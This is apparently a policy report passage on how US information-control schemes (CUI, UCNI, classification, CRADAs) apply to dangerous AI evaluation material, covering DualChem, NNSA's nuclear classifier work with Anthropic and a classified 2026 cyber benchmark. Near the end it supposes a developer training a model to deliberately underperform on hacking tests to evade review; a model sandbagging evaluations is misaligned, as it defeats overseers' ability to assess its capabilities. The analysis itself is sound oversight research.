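The three worst units accounted for 110 of the 145 documents with no designation indicator. In the other six units, the indicator was missing from 35 of 175 documents, or 20 percent. Nearly everyone sampled in the three worst units had a current training certificate, and officials there partly blamed databases and templates that still filled in FOUO automatically. The Air Force wing and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency both used a course that covered only three of the eleven required topics, yet the agency made far fewer mistakes than the wing.

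These are small samples, and the auditors didn't design them to represent the whole department. The audit also tested only whether labels were complete, so a document with a complete CUI banner would have passed even if it contained no CUI.

An Army security official complained that the department's CUI instruction gave people very little help in identifying CUI. The official noted that the department had issued a directive, an instruction and three manuals for classified information. The inspector general replied that staff already had detailed instructions and examples for applying the markings. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because staff can know how to mark a document and still not know whether it needs marking.

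The DoD Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in January 2026 with *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information*. Its staff gathered more than 100 sensitive documents from four earlier reviews, mostly about military aid to Ukraine. Many were reissues of the same order with the same markings, so the staff grouped them into 40 types. Of these, 28 (70 percent) had no designation indicator or still used FOUO.

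The other 12 types all had a limit on who could read them, although ordinary CUI doesn't need one. Eight used FED ONLY or FEDCON. For these limits, the registry defines federal employees as employees of the executive branch, so both limits, read literally, exclude Congress. A National Archives official told the 2023 auditors that nobody had intended this. The Defense Department's website gave conflicting answers on the point until the inspector general complained. If an agency put FEDCON on its AI test results by default, a congressional committee investigating a model might have trouble getting them.

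The department's own figures are much lower. Its components reported that the designation indicator was missing from 9 percent of the more than 48,000 documents they reviewed from 2023 and 11 percent of the 26,000 from 2024. The inspector general believes the problem is more widespread. The true rate is hard to know because the components were checking their own work and the auditors' samples were small. The 20 percent rate outside the three worst units is closer to the department's figures than to the headline 48 percent.

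Classified documents have similar problems. In 2006 GAO found marking errors in 92 of 111 classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense, according to Nextgov's *GAO criticizes DOD classification program* (2006). More recently, inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees both classification and CUI, found errors in 34 percent of 161 classified documents at five agencies. The most common error was a missing list of sources. An agency that classified its AI tests to avoid the confusion over CUI could still mark them incorrectly.

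### Slow adoption and resistance

Agencies were supposed to issue their own CUI policies by the end of 2020. In fiscal year 2019 many told ISOO that they would have their programmes in place by the third quarter of fiscal year 2021. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers 15 departments and 67 other agencies, and shows how far they had got by the end of September 2024:

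| Requirement | Complete | Pending | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI policy | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Physical security | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Computer security | 41% | 54% | 5% |

The Departments of Commerce and Energy, the main agencies that would handle AI tests under CUI or UCNI, had finished their policies. The Department of Health and Human Services, which might handle biology tests, had not. The CIA expected to finish at the end of 2026 and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence at the end of 2029, nine years late. The National Archives, which runs the scheme, was also still working on its policy.

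Agencies report these figures themselves, and ISOO has had trouble checking them. *Audit of NARA's Information Security Oversight Office* (2024), by the Office of Inspector General at the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), reviewed ISOO's work from January 2021 to June 2023. It found that ISOO hadn't carried out all of its CUI duties and had no written process for deciding which agencies to survey, relying instead on institutional memory. ISOO's managers said that limited resources had forced them to put oversight work ahead of writing procedures. In 2009, FAS had warned that staffing for the overseer was uncertain and could decide whether the new policy succeeded.

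In 2009 the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies indicated that they would use the CUI framework for all their sensitive unclassified information. But by 2017 officials from Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and the CIA were objecting to it in a letter to ISOO, according to FAS's *A Bumpy Road for Controlled Unclassified Information*. They said that it would cost billions of dollars, that it left gaps in coverage, and that documents mixing CUI with classified information would be very slow to mark. Mark Bradley, then ISOO's director, said that ISOO had dealt with these problems or could.

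Harry Cooper, a former CIA classification official, objected that CUI would increase secrecy because its markings would point FOIA reviewers to obscure secrecy laws they had often missed. Bradley replied that CUI markings are not a basis for FOIA decisions, and that a public registry lets people scrutinize agencies' restrictions. Both could be right, since seeing a marking can still prompt an official to look for an exemption.

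In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence, asked the White House to rescind the CUI order (Aftergood, 2020, *DNI Tries to Abort Controlled Unclassified Info Policy*). His office estimated that compliance would cost the intelligence agencies more than $1 billion, and Ratcliffe cited "insurmountable hurdles", according to Federal News Network.

The order survived, but in June 2022 the White House began considering whether to revise or replace it. Many agencies slowed or paused their work on CUI because they expected new rules, but the discussions continued through 2024 without producing any. In August 2025 ISOO told President Trump that it was working with National Security Council staff to improve the scheme and was ready to carry out any reforms he ordered. A proposal to add AI test material to CUI could cause another delay if agencies expect the whole scheme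 to change.

### Five ways a label can fail

Sensitivity markings sometimes go on material that doesn't need them. In 2009, Capitol Police papers marked "law enforcement sensitive" turned up on a street. A police spokeswoman said the marking "does not necessarily indicate that the information contained there is such" (FAS, 2009), and officials described it as standard practice. The Capitol Police work for Congress, so CUI rules wouldn't have bound them, but staff anywhere can fall into the same habit. People who see a label on everything have little reason to take it seriously on an AI test's answer key.

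In the 2023 audit, only one of 36 documents from the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing was missing its CUI header and footer, and all 32 staff sampled there had current training. But all six of the office's e-mails that the auditors checked lacked the header, footer and designation indicator, though some may have had an old label instead. Officials across the audited units said that people forgot to mark material, or didn't realise that drafts needed marking too.

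In May 2021 the Defense Department let four of its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, keep using FOUO when they sent information to other intelligence agencies or to the congressional intelligence committees. The Director of National Intelligence hadn't issued CUI guidance, and the department wanted to avoid inconsistent labels within the intelligence community. As a result, the National Security Agency could mark a report FOUO while an Army office had to mark similar information CUI. The department accepted this inconsistency deliberately, because the four agencies belonged to both the department and the intelligence community, which had different rules.

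Some offices kept using old labels after CUI was introduced. When someone uploaded a document to the Central Army Registry, a drop-down menu offered only Unclassified and For Official Use Only (FOUO), not CUI. The command asked for an update after the auditors visited in December 2022 and was still waiting in May 2023. Ratcliffe (2020), *Rescission of Executive Order 13556, Controlled Unclassified Information*, is a memorandum marked FOUO at the top, ten years after the order that was supposed to abolish that label.

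In September 2008 the Defense Department's chief information officer, John Grimes, wrote that the department was hosting thousands of internet sites with insecure file-sharing systems. He complained that "far too much CUI data is still publicly available" from them, as quoted in FAS's *DoD Fails to Control “Controlled Unclassified Info”* (2008). Computerwoche reported in its coverage of GAO-06-385 that some information the Department of Homeland Security shared with state and local governments had also ended up online.

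Leaks can also affect how officials label later documents. FAS pointed out that officials may be tempted to classify restricted unclassified information if agencies can't reliably protect it. Classifying an AI test would shut out most of the people who need to run it.

### Is UCNI more consistent?

UCNI probably leads to fewer labelling mistakes because its trained reviewers work from written guidance. GAO praised training and guidance of that kind in the Energy Department's classification system.

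But none of the error rates above is for UCNI, so they can't show whether its narrower test works better in practice. The long confusion over reviewers' duties, which the department tried to fix in 2008, shows that training and guidance don't prevent every mistake. A scheme as small as UCNI may have few known errors because its staff are careful or because outsiders rarely check. The argument that UCNI is applied consistently therefore rests mainly on its design.

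### Why people get labels wrong, and what would recur in AI testing

The Defense Department figures suggest that software matters at least as much as training. If a template fills in the wrong label, everyone who uses it makes the same mistake without choosing a label. AI testing would be very vulnerable to this because test software can produce hundreds of transcripts from one question, and all of them will be unmarked if someone forgets to set a label at the start. Automation could also apply the right label to every transcript, and in 2023 the inspector general recommended a department-wide tool to fill in markings automatically. But a tool that copies the question's banner onto each transcript wouldn't detect a working exploit in the model's answer.

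Another cause is that so many people can apply a CUI label. Agencies reported that only 1,661 people had the authority to make original classification decisions in fiscal year 2024, but anyone at the Defense Department who creates a document has to decide whether it contains CUI. An expert virologist who writes test questions may have no idea what the CUI Registry contains. Annual training would help a little, but people struggle to remember a long list of categories they rarely use.

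Officials also have poor incentives to mark documents correctly. An official who marks too much rarely faces consequences, while the contractor who receives the document may have to secure its computers to a federal standard. Federal News Network's *DoD looks to ensure programs mark sensitive ‘CUI’ data* reports that the Pentagon has started developing training and tools to help programme managers mark CUI correctly, partly because the label triggers those security requirements. Officials may be tempted to mark too little because filling in the category, the office and the limits on readers takes time. Labelling may therefore depend on how cautious or busy an official is.

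AI evaluators would have an extra reason to mark too much material as CUI. A CUI banner would help prevent a harmless held-out test from ending up in training data, so colleagues would probably approve if an evaluator stretched a category to cover it.

Vague boundaries make these problems worse. Kyzer (2026), in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, writes that contractors still struggle to work out what they must protect and who must identify it. An industry source told Starks that many contractors don't know exactly what CUI is "despite their best efforts", and that agencies don't always mark it clearly. The boundary would be even harder to find in a biology test, where one answer can combine textbook science with a detail that few people know.

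Old habits should cause less trouble in AI testing because the field is new. An agency could build the right labels into its software from the start instead of replacing decades of templates. The group that writes dangerous test questions is also small compared with the Defense Department's workforce. An agency could train a few of them properly, as the Energy Department does for UCNI, and have them check every answer key before it leaves the agency. These reviewers would still need written guidance on which details are dangerous, and they couldn't read every transcript.

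## Whether the rules reach tests written outside government

Even if an agency labelled every document correctly, the rules would not cover most AI test material, because companies and universities write so much of it. CUI covers information that the government creates or holds, or that someone else creates or holds "for or on behalf of the Government". UCNI covers only government information. Neither covers a test set that a company funds itself and keeps on its own computers, until a contract or a handover to the government brings it in.

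### Four routes to the same exam

Three virologists at a start-up might write a test of 200 questions about growing and handling dangerous viruses, with a full answer key. The government's power over the test would depend on how the start-up came to write it, even though the contents would be equally dangerous in every case.

If the start-up writes the exam on its own initiative, neither scheme applies, but some other laws still do. Export rules may stop it from sending controlled production know-how to a foreign colleague, but the Export Administration Regulations generally don't cover published information, so the start-up can often avoid them by publishing. A criminal statute, 18 USC 842(p), forbids people to distribute instructions for weapons of mass destruction if they intend to further a violent federal crime or know that the recipient intends to commit one. Someone who posts an exam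 to measure AI models does not have that intent.

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because Restricted Data can include private work. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. The government can therefore classify a private author's questions about a warhead, but it can't apply even the milder UCNI label to the same author's questions about guarding a weapons plant unless the author used government information.

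Under a contract, whether the rules apply depends on what the agency is buying. If it orders the exam itself, the start-up creates the questions for the government, and they can be CUI as long as a category covers them. The CUI regulation defines "on behalf of an agency" narrowly, excluding companies that handle federal information only incidentally while supplying a product or service. It doesn't define "for", but an exam that an agency ordered and paid for seems a clear example.

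If the agency instead pays the start-up to run its existing exam on a new model, the start-up produces only the results for the government, and the questions probably remain its own. Many contracts would mix the two arrangements. If the start-up adds 40 questions for the agency, it should keep them separate from its original 200, or it may have to protect all 240 to a federal standard.

It is harder to tell whether the rules cover tests written under grants. A university with a grant to study how models handle virology is normally doing its own research with federal money, so its test probably isn't "for" the agency unless the grant requires the university to deliver it. The UCNI rules are simpler because they treat any information the government pays someone to produce as government information.

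The start-up could also write the exam alone and then give CAISSI a copy. That copy could become CUI, but the start-up could still publish the original the next day.

The government can also send information back to the start-up. If a government virologist corrects the third step of a protocol and returns the answer key, that correction may be CUI because it came from an agency, even though the rest of the document isn't. The start-up would have to protect that one step if it had agreed to CUI terms. Such exchanges may become more common. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports new government agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

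| How the exam came about | Can it be CUI? | Can it be UCNI, if it concerns a weapons plant? |
|---|---|---|
| A company writes it alone | No, unless it repeats information from an agency | No, unless it repeats government information |
| An agency orders it under a contract | Yes, if a category covers it | Yes |
| A company and a federal laboratory write it together | The laboratory's copy can; the company's depends largely on the agreement | Probably |
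| A company writes it alone and gives an agency a copy | Only the agency's copy | Perhaps the agency's copy |

### What a joint agreement protects

In a CRADA, the outside partner may contribute money to the joint research, but the federal laboratory may not pay the partner, according to the statute's text in PolicyRisk's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*. The statute also distinguishes a CRADA from a purchasing contract, so the CUI clause that the government plans to add to its contracts wouldn't automatically apply, and the parties would have to write their own handling terms.

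The partner's own secrets get the strongest protection. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtains from the partner, and the statute sets no time limit on this ban. According to Midpage, a legal research service, when the company Hitkansut sued the government, the court held that the ban extends to civil discovery, in which each side demands documents from the other.

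Joint results get less protection. The laboratory's director may protect them for up to five years after they are developed, which can include exempting them from FOIA, but only if they would count as a trade secret or confidential business information had the partner supplied them. At the Energy Department, one of the parties must also mark them, according to OSTI, the department's scientific information office.

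If NIST's staff write held-out test questions with a company under a CRADA, NIST could protect them for five years, even from a FOIA request. That is longer than most tests stay useful, and the protection could include harmless questions that no CUI category covers. The questions would need some commercial value, which they probably have if the partner sells testing.

The same arrangement works poorly for a production protocol that will be just as dangerous after five years. In 2021 Congress let agencies extend the protection to a total of up to 30 years, but only for information that could reasonably need that long "to reach commercialization". The statute gives nuclear technology as an example. A nerve agent protocol would not be commercialized, so an agency would need another legal ground, such as classification, to withhold it after five years.

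The time limit also applies only to the government. If the partner wants to publish the joint questions, the agreement has to stop it.

### DualChem

CAISI and the company Scale AI have produced one test under such an agreement, a chemistry exam for AI models called DualChem. They announced the partnership in February 2025, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. Scale AI said developers could have it test their models and then choose whether to share the results with government institutes. It suggested mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects.

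Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale released DualChem on 28 October 2026.

The test has 600 questions on subjects including designing, synthesising and purifying molecules. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, explains that each question could come from a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. CAISSI and other government specialists helped decide the scope and the types of question.

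Scale tested more than 30 models. On average they got about half the questions right, and the best reached about 67 percent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored around 32 percent unaided and 48 percent with a model's help. The assisted score is about what the average model scored alone, so the participants may have added little to the model's answers.

The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that the researchers had not found the expected pattern, in which a model refuses more often as the risk rises and the benefit falls. The models' ratings of each question's danger also agreed only weakly with the experts'.

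Scale published a summary of these findings, a research paper and the models' results, but withheld the questions. Its announcement links to the results without saying that the questions are private, and doesn't mention CUI. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale wanted questions no model had seen before, which is a concern about contamination. An expert answer key to 600 ambiguous questions about synthesis might well need protection for safety too.

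If CAISSI has a copy of the questions, the legal protection for that copy depends on who developed them. If they are Scale's own confidential information, CAISSI may never disclose them. If the government's contribution makes them joint results, CAISSI may protect each question for up to five years. Assuming the work took place between the agreement and the release, the last of these five-year protections would expire between February 2030 and October 2031. Scale could publish its own copy sooner unless the agreement forbids it, but it has a commercial reason not to.

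Scale also had to show the questions to many outsiders. Putting 600 questions to 30 models once each takes 18,000 requests, and DualChem stays held out only if the companies hosting the models don't train on what they receive. If the questions had been CUI, Scale would have needed an approved service for every hosted model, and the volunteers with chemistry degrees would have needed a lawful government purpose to read them.

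Fenkell hopes DualChem will be a "blueprint" and says Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. If a test contained working weapons protocols, the parties would need to agree on handling rules at the start, because the CRADA statute protects commercially valuable information and has no criterion for danger.

### Nuclear information that Anthropic could use

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, faced a harder problem when it began working with the AI developer Anthropic. Its experts know what makes an answer about weapons dangerous, but much of what they know is classified.

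In April 2024 NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA ran the model in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. NNSA later extended the tests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing there lets officials ask classified questions, but engineers without clearances can't read the transcripts to find out what went wrong.

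After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, NNSA prepared the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared with our team". The company used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

Anthropic and NNSA then had to check the classifier without exposing NNSA's classified information or Anthropic users' private conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, and how NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, so the agency never had to hand over its classified tests.

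The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy of 96.2 percent implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, leaving perhaps 80 harmless ones, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of two or three percent. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic acknowledges that artificial prompts don't capture the grey areas of real conversations well, so the arrangement protected both sides' secrets but made the test somewhat less realistic.

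Anthropic doesn't say what label the list carried, or whether the staff who used it had clearances. If the list was UCNI, uncleared staff could have qualified for routine access under a formal agreement, and any prompt that repeated the list's contents could have been UCNI too. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. To do so, Anthropic would have had to leave out any UCNI or confirm that each recipient qualified to see it.

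This kind of cooperation depends on good relations. In early 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon request to drop its ban on using its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The Energy Department began reviewing its own Anthropic contracts, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. An agreement can oblige a company to keep protecting material it has already received, but neither side has to share anything new once the relationship ends.

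### Unclassified schemes for private companies

The government can control unclassified material that a private company wrote for itself, as it does with Safeguards Information. This category covers security details of commercial reactors and certain nuclear material, such as alarm layouts and guards' response plans. Under section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, anyone who produces, receives or acquires Safeguards Information must protect it. A power company must therefore protect the security plan its staff wrote for its plant, even without a government contract.

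The access rules for Safeguards Information are stricter than those for CUI or UCNI. A reader must need to know the information and ordinarily has to pass a background check that covers employment, education, personal references and an FBI fingerprint search of criminal records. The rules exempt some people, including members of Congress. Holders may process the most sensitive Safeguards Information only on computers with no connection to a network that unauthorised people can use, so an evaluator couldn't put it into an ordinary commercial model.

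The Commission can enforce these rules because it licenses the plants, so it knows where they are, inspects them, and can fine the operators or suspend their licences. Nobody needs a comparable federal licence to write an AI test, and a dangerous virology exam could come from a university laboratory or a graduate student working at home.

Congress took a gentler approach with Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 encourages companies to tell the government about weaknesses in power grids, water systems and other essential services. A company sends the information to the Department of Homeland Security and states that it is doing so voluntarily and expects the information to be protected.

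If the information qualifies, officials can't release it under federal, state or local public records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, no one can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can face up to a year in prison and must be fired.

The 2002 act does not restrict what the company does with its own copy. A developer might already be able to use the act for a hacking test based on real weaknesses in a power company's control system. A virology answer key probably wouldn't qualify, because it contains no information about the security of infrastructure.

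### A law for private AI tests

Congress could copy the 2002 act for AI tests fairly easily. Developers who gave dangerous tests to CAISI would then know that officials couldn't release them and that nobody could use them directly in a lawsuit. This might lead companies to share material they now keep to themselves. It would not stop a developer from publishing an answer key after giving it to CAISI.

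Congress would need to pass a law closer to section 147 to control the developer's own copy. The White House couldn't control that copy by adding a CUI category, because CUI would still apply only to information with a link to the government. The new law would have to define the dangerous content, specify who decides whether a test contains it, and set a deadline for the decision.

The hardest choice would be who the rules should cover. Covering every author would include the most dangerous material, but many authors would never have heard of the rules. Covering only large AI developers would be easier to enforce because there are few of them, but it would leave out the three virologists at the start-up.

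Agencies could get some of the same effect without a new law by attaching conditions to the assistance that developers want. A company that asked for NNSA's list of warning signs could agree to protect its own nuclear-related AI tests to the same standard. This would work best with companies that already cooperate, but a careless author who wanted nothing from the government could still publish.

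### The free-speech objection

A law that barred virologists from posting exams they wrote themselves would be open to challenge under the First Amendment, which protects much technical writing. Because the law would restrict speech based on its content, courts would ordinarily uphold it only if it served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary.

If the virologist needed official permission before posting, the law would also impose a prior restraint, a ban that takes effect before publication, which courts view with special suspicion. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban.

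The government did better at first in its 1979 case against *The Progressive*. A federal judge temporarily barred the magazine's hydrogen bomb article, although its author, Howard Morland, had worked from public material and interviews. Zhang and Henderson recount that the government called the article dangerous because it explained concepts that nobody had previously disclosed "in conjunction with one another". That argument could also apply to an exam assembled from scattered papers. But the government abandoned the case before an appeals court ruled, so the decision is a weak precedent. Judges might also hesitate to extend it from hydrogen bombs to viruses that many biologists study.

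Supporters of a law could rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations. That ban applied to people who worked with or for a known group, whereas a virologist who posts an exam is addressing the public. Congress could require proof of harmful intent, as it did for weapons instructions, which would make the law much easier to defend. But the law would then not cover an author who carelessly publishes a dangerous answer key, which is the main case a middle tier is meant to address.

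People who have agreed to secrecy have a weaker objection to limits on what they publish. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit any writing about the agency for review, then published a book without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced the agreement and let the government take his profits from the book. An evaluator who signs for a government answer key is in a somewhat similar position, unlike a virologist who wrote every question and made no such agreement.

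A law might have a better chance if it covered only working production steps that weren't already public, left authors free to publish scores and harmless questions, and made the government go to court within days to defend a ban. It would still burden people who want to prove that a model is unsafe, because a researcher who got a model to write a working protocol would have to black out the best evidence.

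Zhang and Henderson question whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest putting more effort into later steps. For a dangerous virus, one such step would be screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could catch a buyer whether the instructions came from a leaked answer key or the model itself.

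## The classified cyber benchmark of 2026

The government can classify a test it writes, without a new law, if the contents are dangerous enough. In 2026 it decided to do this for tests of AI hacking. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gives agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.

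The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for the benchmark. They must consult NIST, but the order doesn't mention NIST's AI testing centre. The agencies must also set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't say whether the recipients will need clearances.

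The order also calls for a voluntary framework, which it doesn't describe as classified. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing models.

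### An unclassified framework that nobody published

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict AI models without a licensing scheme. It gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

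On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with leading AI companies at the White House.

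Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt.

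Also on 3 August, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to senior officials. In the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they asked the administration to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded" framework, and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, they also asked how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal.

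Four days later the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed FOIA requests with four agencies for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it. It sued on 1 September, after none had produced records. The complaint states that the group isn't seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that only the benchmarking was meant to be classified under the order.

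On 9 September, 28 organisations from both left and right, including the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump to release the framework. In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but said it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

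### The September and October responses

The government first answered the lawsuit with 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) was surprised by the quick response but described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of records, including the framework's text and the documents naming trusted partners.

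On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied for all four agencies. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which cites the letter and an index of the records that Protect Democracy posted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, as well as a September agreement between the administration and Protect Democracy.

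| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by another statute), 5 (privileged) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners had clearance for early access | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

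It is odd that Exemption 1 was used for the framework, because an official had called it unclassified in August. The seven pages may include the classified threshold, or officials may have classified the document after the request arrived. The letter reportedly warns of "grave damage to national security", which isn't the standard for any of the three classification levels.

If the emails were classified when officials sent them, the labs would have needed cleared staff and secure systems to receive them.

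The other exemptions also might not apply to the framework. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. That law seems a poor fit for rules that officials wrote themselves. Exemption 5 covers advice given before a decision, among other things, but the framework was finished and several companies had been briefed on it.

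A CUI marking doesn't exempt a record from FOIA, so a middle-tier label would not have solved the government's problem. The lack of an exemption gives officials a reason to classify a document that they could otherwise have marked CUI and shared with uncleared developers. It is unknown whether that happened here.

### The case for classification and the case against

The best reason to classify a detailed hacking benchmark is that, as Campus Technology notes, malicious actors could use it to evaluate or improve their own systems. Someone training a model to break into networks needs difficult tasks and a reliable way to check whether the model succeeded, and a good benchmark provides both. The NSA may also want to use software flaws or methods it knows about from intelligence work, which it couldn't put in an unclassified test.

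Secrecy makes planning harder for developers, because a company can't tell in advance whether its next model will cross a threshold it has never seen. If the model crosses it, the company may face a 30-day review during which its own engineers can barely use the model. The framework is voluntary, but after the June directive, companies may not feel free to refuse. The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

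Nolan reports that smaller labs worry customers will prefer models that look government-approved. Those customers won't know which tests the government ran or what counted as a pass. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The order's sentence on this is ambiguous, and that reading is reasonable, though the order does require the Director to consult other officials. If a task's answer key is wrong, for example, a capable model may fail the task, and its developer can't point out the error without seeing the key.

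In October the federation proposed that the Defense Department appoint as outside assessors federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also proposed that NIST consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.

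The research centres already have secure facilities, so they could check the benchmark without declassifying it. The federation also argues that the centres have no stake in the outcome, because their agreements restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers for money. But they do depend on the government, and several have worked with the agencies behind the benchmark, so a centre might hesitate to tell an important sponsor that its test is bad. Even so, the centres would be better placed to find errors in the answer key than a developer who can't see it. The second proposal is easier to carry out, since NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the tests.

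### Which parts needed classification?

The government hasn't published the benchmark, so any answer has to be an estimate based on what such tests usually contain. The tasks, threshold, procedure, eligibility criteria and results also have to be considered separately, because releasing them would do different kinds of harm.

A task that requires a model to break into a real military network through an unpatched flaw is a strong candidate for classification. The government produced it, it concerns a system that matters to national security, and an official could easily describe the damage from a leak. If the flaw were in a civilian agency's software, the CUI category for information system vulnerabilities might be enough. Uncleared engineers could then work on the task, although officials might struggle to withhold it under FOIA.

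A single puzzle on an invented server probably wouldn't meet the standard for classification. Officials could argue that several hundred puzzles together reveal which attacks the NSA fears most, but secrecy would often be meant mainly to keep the answers out of training data. A contract can keep them out, as Scale AI's private DualChem questions suggest. The agencies could also publish a few retired puzzles to show developers their style and difficulty.

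Suppose the threshold for a covered model is solving 30 of 50 tasks. Without the tasks, an attacker would learn very little from that number, but a developer wouldn't learn much either. The government could publish a description in words, such as "can find an unknown flaw in a well-defended network and exploit it without human help", from which a developer would learn more.

The government has some reason to keep the exact cutoff private. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to do slightly worse on hacking tasks during tests, which would be easier if the developer knew how many tasks the model had to fail. The government could give the cutoff only to developers that agreed not to disclose it, but CUI has no obvious category for it. The provisional category for Operations Security Information might cover it as an indicator of the government's intentions.

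Publication would have been the best choice for the procedure. Knowing how to submit a model, which officials review it, how long they have and how to contest their decision wouldn't help anyone break into a computer. The layout of the secure environment and its logging system might need protection, but the government could put those details in a separate annex. The senators suggested the same arrangement for the reply to their letter, but according to the October letter, none of the seven pages could be separated and released.

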